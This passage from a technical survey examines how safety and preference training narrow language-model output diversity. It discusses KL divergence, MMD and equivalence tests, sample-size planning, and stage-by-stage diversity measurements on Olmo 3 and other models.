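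Other work on steering uses narrower measures. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) computes the divergence only on tokens that indicate a refusal, and penalizes any increase in their probability on benign prompts. This suits its purpose, because the steering is supposed to change other tokens, but it can't detect changes in which stories or arguments a model gives when it answers. *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes a method designed to leave benign prompts unaffected, and plots activations that barely move on them. A plot of a few main directions can miss movement in the others, and it doesn't show how the probabilities of replies changed.

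The KL divergence on benign replies is the closest of these measurements to the comparison a developer needs, but a low value wouldn't show that acceptable replies to edgy prompts kept the same relative probabilities.

### Two-sample tests on text

Outside auditors often can't see token probabilities, but they can collect replies from both systems and test whether the two sets could come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For replies to the same prompt, it is

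(average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

If similarity is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise, two draws from the filtered baseline in the five-reply example match 31.3% of the time. Two acceptable draws at a temperature of 0.5 match 43.0% of the time, and one draw from each distribution matches 35.5% of the time. The MMD is therefore 0.313 + 0.430 − 0.711 = 0.032. To check whether this could be chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times, recalculates the MMD each time, and reports a difference if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

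Long replies almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies have the same token. They tested this on 25 prompts that asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages, each up to 50 tokens long. With an average of ten samples per prompt from each model, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. (Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that exists.)

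Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples of code. After only 42 training steps, the test detected a change in the model's Wikipedia continuations more than half the time. They suggest this could matter for unlearning and model editing, which are meant to change only one kind of output. The result also means a model with new safety training will probably fail a strict test of equality, so a developer needs to know how large the change is.

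Counting matches by position can make two nearly identical texts look different, because one extra word at the start of a reply shifts every later word. The test can also miss a real change. Suppose one model writes "hot tea" and "cold beer" half the time each, while another writes "hot beer" and "cold tea" half the time each. Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the MMD is zero even though they never give the same reply.

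The test can also be weak. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that its power to detect compression of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the false-alarm rate expected when there is no difference. It also found large distances between copies of the same model, even from a reputable provider. An auditor should therefore first compare two separate sets of replies from the old system.

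### Diversity scores

Diversity scores measure how much a system's own replies differ from one another. Common ones include:

- **Distinct n-grams:** the share of short word sequences that aren't repeats. This detects stock phrases, but it gives gibberish a high score and can count a paraphrase as a new idea.
- **Embedding distance:** the average distance between replies after another model has turned each into a vector. This picks up differences in topic better than differences in plot or argument.
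- **Vendi score:** an effective number of different replies. The calculation starts with a table of similarities between all pairs of replies and divides it by the number of replies. The score is the exponential of the entropy of this table's eigenvalues. Ten replies made up of five copies each of two unrelated texts score 2. The result depends on how one measures similarity.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of how much two replies differ with people's judgements. Eleven annotators decided whether the two replies in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Embedding distance correlated at 0.78 with the majority view, vocabulary differences at 0.63, and a score based on file compression at only 0.28. Language models did better, at 0.90 to 0.94, when they were told what counts as a difference for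 that kind of task, such as a new plot in a story. All the replies came from GPT-4o and each category had only 15 pairs, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

Averaging several diversity scores can hide a loss of diversity that shows up in one of them. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, drew 16 replies per prompt from versions of LLaMA-7B trained in different ways. The average of three diversity scores was similar across the training methods, but the embedding score alone suggested that preference optimization generally made replies less varied than supervised fine-tuning did.

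A score also needs a reference value, because more variety isn't always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the chance that two of a model's replies match by the chance that two replies from the target distribution match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the target, and 2 means it has half as many effective choices. In the five-reply example, a temperature of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.430/0.313, or about 1.4. On survey questions, three of the four models tested had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 relative to human answers. On coding tasks, where the paper measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers.

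Skobelev and colleagues prove that the two match probabilities can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from target to model. A small divergence therefore guarantees similar diversity, but the converse doesn't hold. The bound applies to whole replies, so at 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token reply has a divergence of 1 nat. The bound is then 1, which any two probabilities satisfy.

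### Equal diversity, different viewpoints

Suppose people ask a model for an argument about banning cars from a city centre. Before safety training, it bases its argument equally often on air pollution, shopkeepers' income and the needs of disabled drivers. After training, it bases its argument equally often on air pollution, noise and road accidents. Any score that counts distinct arguments is 3.0 in both cases, even though the model argued against the ban two thirds of the time before training and never does afterwards.

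The last row of the earlier table has the same problem, since reversing the probabilities of A to D leaves their effective number at 3.5. A diversity score describes one system at a time and ignores which replies produce the variety. To see what changed, someone has to sort replies from both systems into the same categories and compare the shares. In the car example, two thirds of the probability has moved. A two-sample test might detect the shift without categories, but it wouldn't identify the missing viewpoint.

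### Pass@k, accuracy and refusal rates

Pass@k can stay high even when most of the correct solutions become rare. A developer can detect some of that loss by counting the different correct methods among the samples.

Benchmark accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with the originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out. Accuracy tests also usually score only a model's top answer, so they can't measure how it divides probability among the others.

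Over-refusal rates show when a model stops answering harmless prompts, but not when its answers become less varied. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports refusals on 250 benign XSTest prompts and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A model could do well on both and still write the same story every time it is asked for one. The refusal rate is also imprecise with only 250 prompts. If a model refuses 5% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 6% would be indistinguishable from chance.

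### How many samples to draw

If a kind of reply has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%. A 95% chance requires roughly 3/p draws, so a kind of reply that occurs once in a thousand draws needs about 3,000.

These figures apply only to seeing the reply at least once. If its probability falls from 1% to 0.5%, it still has a 78% chance of appearing in 300 draws, so seeing it doesn't show that its probability is unchanged. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 4,700 replies from each system.

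The counts refer to replies left after filtering. On a prompt where only 1% of the old system's replies are acceptable, collecting 300 acceptable replies takes about 30,000 draws. Pooling replies from similar prompts reduces the number of draws needed per prompt, but the result then describes the average over those prompts.

### Why a non-significant difference isn't equality

Suppose a kind of reply appears 10 times in 100 samples before a change and 5 times in 100 afterwards. The count has halved, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.18). The 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of about 1 percentage point to a fall of about 11, so the sample is too small to show whether the reply has become much less common or no less common at all.

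An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis of no difference. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) start from the hypothesis that two distributions differ by at least a stated margin, and conclude that they are equivalent only if the data are strong enough to reject it. For a single share, the simplest version uses two tests, one to rule out a rise as large as the margin and one to rule out a fall that large. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

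With a margin of 2 points, the sample of 100 fails. If the developer draws 2,000 replies from each system and counts 200 before and 195 afterwards, the interval runs from a rise of 1.3 points to a fall of 1.8, so the share passes. Passing with 2,000 replies takes some luck, because even if both true shares are exactly 10%, a developer needs about 3,900 replies from each system for an 80% chance of passing.

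Liu and Gandy extend the idea to whole distributions with the MMD, which they define as the square root of the version above. They repeatedly resample each set of data to estimate how far sampling error could shift the measured distance. They declare equivalence only if the measured distance plus this allowance is below the margin. A simpler version based on a normal approximation gave a result of equivalence too often when the margin was small. They tested the MMD versions on simulated numbers and images of handwritten digits, so the tests' reliability on text is still unknown.

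They also suggest choosing the smallest margin that gives the test a set chance of passing when the distributions are identical or nearly so. But this gives a developer who collects less data a wider margin. For a safety measure, it makes more sense to decide first how much loss users could accept, then collect enough data to test for it. The margin should also depend on the size of the category, since a margin of 2 percentage points would let a viewpoint with a 1% share disappear without failing the test.

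In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) score replies for a behaviour such as toxicity and test for a shift larger than a chosen tolerance. Their test works like a series of bets against the claim that the shift is within the tolerance. The betting starts with one unit of money, and the test reports a change if this grows to 20. If the claim is true, the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%, so an auditor can keep checking as data arrive. This is useful for monitoring, and the test detected some deliberately altered models within hundreds of prompts. But it isn't an equivalence test, because it assumes that the systems are close until the data show otherwise. When it reports no change, there can simply be too little data. It also can't detect changes that don't affect the chosen score.

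### Results for each type of content

Suppose dark fiction makes up 2% of replies, and half of its probability moves to blander stories while nothing else changes. The average total variation distance is then 0.01, which looks negligible, as the overall figures did in the earlier count of 10,000 replies.

Existing tests find larger differences on some types of content than on others. When Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released, and coding and chat prompts exposed more differences than Wikipedia prompts. Dutta and colleagues found that one compression method changed 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on an easier test of everyday physical reasoning.

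A developer should therefore run the equivalence test separately for each type of content and require every test to pass. Running several tests this way doesn't raise the risk of falsely claiming that everything is unchanged, since a single failure is enough to rule the claim out. But it takes more data, because each type needs enough samples of its own.

### A short protocol

1. Before collecting data, list the types of content to test, including edgy but acceptable ones. Set the largest acceptable loss for each and calculate the sample size.
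2. Draw replies from the old and new systems with the same prompts and settings. Draw a second set from the old system as a control.
3. Have people, or a classifier other than the one under test, judge every reply without knowing which system wrote it. Record the remaining harmful replies and the unnecessary refusals, then discard the unacceptable replies from all sets.
4. If token probabilities are available, compute the KL divergence and total variation for each type of content and at each position in the reply.
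5. Sort the acceptable replies by viewpoint, plot or method, whichever suits the task, and run an equivalence test on the shares.
6. Run a two-sample test to look for changes that the categories miss, and check that the old system passes against its own control set.
7. Report each type of content as equivalent, changed or undecided, and give the worst result beside the average.

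## How much of the lost variety is the removal of bad outputs

Some of the variety a model loses in post-training is nonsense and wrong answers, which an exact filter would also remove. Any further loss means training has sharpened the distribution over acceptable replies.

### Two readings of the same drop

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-n. Models trained with RLHF performed better than models with supervised fine-tuning alone on inputs unlike their training data, but their outputs were less diverse, both for the same input and across different inputs.

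In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that the apparent loss of variety is largely the result of quality control. They put 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 other open-ended questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, with five replies per question. They measured how similar two replies were by the share of distinct word stems they had in common. GPT-4 rated the replies' helpfulness from 1 to 5. The middle row for each set of questions shows the base model with a few example answers in its prompt.

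| | Helpfulness | Similarity between replies | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed topics, base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| Disputed topics, base with examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
| Disputed topics, chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |
| Open-ended, base | 3.08 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Open-ended, base with examples | 4.34 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Open-ended, chat | 4.94 | 0.34 | 552 |

The chat model's replies were two to three times as similar to one another as the base model's. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a chat reply covered everything in each base reply. The base replies with the most content missing from the chat reply tended to be unhelpful. On the disputed topics, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while most chat replies presented both sides, so some of the variety that had been spread across replies now appeared within single replies.

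That benefits someone who wants an overview of a dispute, but a filter would leave an acceptable one-sided answer with its original share. The benefit also doesn't carry over to fiction, because a model can't put five plots into one story. Helpfulness is a graded score, so a brief "no" may be acceptable and still score low. What Lake and colleagues call quality control therefore includes some sharpening.

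Their own table suggests that much of the extra similarity wasn't necessary. Adding examples to the prompt gave the base model about 70% of the chat model's gain in helpfulness on both sets of questions, but only a third of the increase in similarity on disputed topics and a little over half on the others. The prompted replies were also shorter, which may account for part of the difference, since long replies have more chances to share words. But length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies on the disputed topics averaged only 98 words and were the most alike of all, with a similarity of 0.45.

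### Losses at each training stage

The most detailed measurements come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 checkpoints, or saved copies, of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The checkpoints comprise the base model and three lines of training that start from it:

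- **Think** had supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks.
- **Instruct** started from the Think model after its supervised stage. It had further supervised fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, then its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** had only reinforcement learning, in six versions with different rewards or amounts of training.

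Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task. They discarded any reasoning text and computed the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
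|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

In both lines the largest loss comes from supervised fine-tuning, which is neither targeted removal nor preference optimization. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match the variety of its training data, and data from two teachers have little variety. The broader data in the Instruct line restored some of the variety lost earlier. The teachers had themselves been post-trained, so the Olmo models may have inherited some sharpening from the teachers' reinforcement learning or preference optimization. The experiment can't separate that from the effect of having few teachers.

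The small DPO figure for Think is also a misleading measure of DPO's effect, because only 38% of the base diversity was left when DPO began. DPO removed about a tenth of what was left, compared with more than a third in the Instruct line. Averages over tasks hide large swings too. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21% of the base value, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37%.

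The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but most of them had hardly improved. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that barely changes keeps its variety whatever reward it is trained on, so this result is weak evidence that yes-or-no rewards preserve variety.

### Variety among correct answers

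Six of the tasks have an automatic check: three sets of mathematics problems, two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP) and IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows instructions about its form. For prompts in these tasks with at least two correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues also computed diversity among the correct answers alone. The base model's diversity on this measure approximates what would remain if a filter removed all of its wrong answers and nothing else.

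For the Instruct model on GSM8K, diversity fell from 0.172 to 0.078 among all answers and from 0.135 to 0.074 among correct ones. The share of the loss that persists among correct answers is therefore

(0.135 − 0.074) / (0.172 − 0.078) = 65%.

The table shows this calculation for each task, based on the paper's appendix, alongside the shares given in the main text.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Share persisting, recalculated | Share persisting, main text |
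|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The Think model gives similar results, with 95% on IFEval, 70–71% on mathematics and 65% on MBPP. The main text's figures may be averages over other checkpoints, which could explain the smaller mismatches. The MBPP mismatch is harder to explain, but 38% is exactly 100% minus 62%, so the main text's figure may be the share due to removed errors, given by mistake.

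Diversity among correct GSM8K answers fell by 45% in the Instruct model and 63% in the Think model, which are large relative drops. The paper's discussion section calls this narrowing modest, which is true in absolute terms because correct solutions to the same math problem are similar to begin with.

Removing errors explains nearly all the lost variety only on HumanEval, and that result is the least reliable. The appendix gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. In the table with the lower figure, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. If those figures are right, the filtered baseline comes from at most 23 problems, probably the easiest ones. The other tasks are affected less, but there too a trained model solves more problems than the base model, so the two averages cover different sets of problems.

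A second measure, which compares the structure of correct programs, supports the recalculated MBPP figure. On a scale where 1 means no shared structure, diversity on MBPP fell from 0.93 to 0.69 in the Instruct model and to 0.59 in the Think model. On HumanEval it stayed at 0.59 in the Instruct model and fell to 0.53 in the Think model.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the lost variety is partly the removal of bad outputs and partly a narrowing among good ones, in proportions that depend on the task. The results in their appendix give more support to narrowing, the more worrying explanation, because well over half of the loss persists among correct answers on five of the six tasks. The trained models did become more reliable. On GSM8K, taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points to 80%, still well below the 93% that Think reached with a single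 answer.

### Stories and questions of value

No program can label a story correct, so Karouzos and colleagues give no such split for open-ended tasks. The total losses on these tasks are among the largest. On prompts for short fiction, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective stories out of 16 to 2.6 in both the Think and Instruct lines. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value, it fell from 4.6 to 1.6. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. But a story can lose a comparison and still be acceptable, so we can't infer from the win rate how many stories a filter would have removed.

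A rough calculation shows how many bad stories the quality-control reading would need. Average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in both lines. Suppose that a share s of the base model's stories were bad, that acceptable stories already had an average distance of 0.20 from each other, and that every pair with a bad story in it had a distance of 1, meaning that the two stories were unrelated. The overall average would be

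0.20 × (1 − s)² + 1 × [1 − (1 − s)²].

For this to equal 0.54, s has to be about 24%, or higher if the bad stories had anything in common with the rest. A base model might well write that many poor stories, since nobody has trained it to follow a request. But it is very unlikely that a quarter of its replies to ordinary fiction prompts were harmful. If 5% were, removing them would leave an average distance of at least 0.49 under the same assumption. Removing harmful text can therefore explain only a small part of the lost variety on these prompts, while removing bad writing could explain much more.

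On other measures, the loss looks smaller or even becomes a gain. The Think model's stories scored 0.80 for distinct word sequences, compared with 0.23 for the base model's, so their wording was more varied. On a classifier that detects contradictions between texts, they scored 1.12, barely below the base model's 1.16, which suggests that they still described different events. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't be used to identify which perspectives disappeared.

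### Disagreement between measures and recipes

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Liu drew ten answers per question from each model and grouped answers that shared enough word pairs. All ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned one. Overall, diversity was 2.6 times lower after tuning.

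The comparison has a serious weakness here because Liu didn't remove false answers before measuring the base model's diversity, so some of the lost groups may have been misconceptions. The Olmo results on the same questions provide a partial check. Embedding diversity fell by 67% in the Instruct line and 79% in the Think line, while accuracy also fell, from 10% to between 8% and 9%. Wrong answers didn't become rarer, so removing them can't explain the loss of diversity in those models. However, such low accuracy suggests strict scoring, and some answers marked wrong may have been acceptable.

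Liu also attributes the loss to a different stage, DPO. In Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B, the share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. But supervised fine-tuning could remove much of the variety without raising this share, as long as the answers to each question still formed at least two groups. The share also depends heavily on how one groups the answers. In a larger test on 790 questions, 40% had a single group when Liu compared word pairs and 79% when Liu compared embeddings.

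The training recipe also makes a difference. Tulu 3 was trained with DPO and then reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and its answers all fell into a single group on only 0.5% of questions. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of complete outputs. Liu's figures fit this, since the average entropy per token after DPO was still 66% of the base model's.

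*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reports a method that beat RLHF on both quality and diversity in all of its experiments. If this result holds, RLHF removes more variety than better replies require. The method makes the output distribution as spread out as possible while holding quality above a set level. In the same experiments, Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning was usually more diverse than RLHF, but on one Llama model it was the least diverse method tested, and on two its quality fell below that of the starting model.

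A preference-trained model can also offer more variety than its base model when only high-quality outputs are counted, according to Shypula and colleagues (2025), whom Karouzos and colleagues cite. One possible reason is that a base model writes few good replies, so a small sample contains few different ones. Sampling from the base model until enough replies pass a filter would remove that disadvantage but take more computing.

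### Viewpoints that users can no longer request

Lost variety matters less if users can still get a missing reply by asking for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether they can, using questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. Because both answers are reasonable, none of the variety lost in this experiment comes from removing bad outputs.

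Researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, then tested them on new questions. Some prompts were neutral, while others described a principle and told the model to follow it. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon picked the favoured side on nearly all neutral prompts. At first they could still follow an instruction to take either side, but as training went on, they increasingly gave the favoured answer regardless of the instruction.

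DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1 had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty increased the loss of variety. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in free-form answers, though further training weakened this ability too.

On most questions where steering failed, the models could no longer tell which answer matched which principle. They rarely recognized the requested answer but refused to give it. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3.1 models that had almost entirely lost the ability to follow steering or match answers to principles. They trained the models only on the matching task, but scores for both abilities rose above 90%, and the models mostly still favored their default viewpoint. Some of the recovery may come from similar wording in the two kinds of prompt, but its speed suggests that the earlier training had suppressed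 the other viewpoint without erasing it.

These experiments are deliberately extreme. The training data favour one side of a single value, whereas developers train deployed models on many goals at once. Dierking and colleagues say they don't mean to describe deployed models. The result is best read as a warning about preference data in which one acceptable viewpoint almost always wins.

They also propose a correction that sets a target share for each viewpoint. It multiplies each reply's probability under the RLHF optimum by its viewpoint's target share divided by that viewpoint's current share. Suppose replies A and C take one side of a dispute and B and D the other. Under the tilted distribution with graded rewards, A and C together have 78% and B and D 22%. Setting both sides to 50% would change the probabilities of A, B, C and D from 0.746, 0.206, 0.038 and 0.009 to about 0.48, 0.48,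 0.02 and 0.02. This restores variety between viewpoints but leaves the sharpening within each one, so A is still 20 times as likely as C, compared with 2.7 times before the tilt. In a preliminary test with a Llama 3 model, a practical version of the correction moved the mix of viewpoints closer to its target in both settings tried.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a targeted method with preference optimization at equal harm rates on open-ended prompts. Most compare a model before and after training, or one training method with another. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines story prompts with a safety test, because a wider range of replies may include more unsafe ones, but it compares objectives for supervised fine-tuning. Kruszewski and colleagues compared training towards the filtered distribution with ordinary reinforcement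 learning, but on proofs that a program could check.

The harm rates have to match because a method can preserve variety by removing less. In the five-reply example, a larger β kept more of reply D but also more of the harmful reply E. At β = 0.2, the tilt with graded rewards leaves E at 0.06%, and a filter that redraws rejected replies would match this if it missed 1.2% of harmful replies. With that filter, the acceptable replies would be as varied as 3.5 equally likely ones, compared with about two under the tilt.

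That calculation assumes a filter that never blocks an acceptable reply and training that reaches its optimum exactly. A real test would start both methods from the same supervised fine-tuned model, so that variety lost during fine-tuning isn't attributed to preference optimization. Researchers would adjust the filter's threshold and the strength of the KL penalty until both systems produced equally few harmful replies to the same prompts. They could then compare the range of stories, jokes and arguments that each system still writes.
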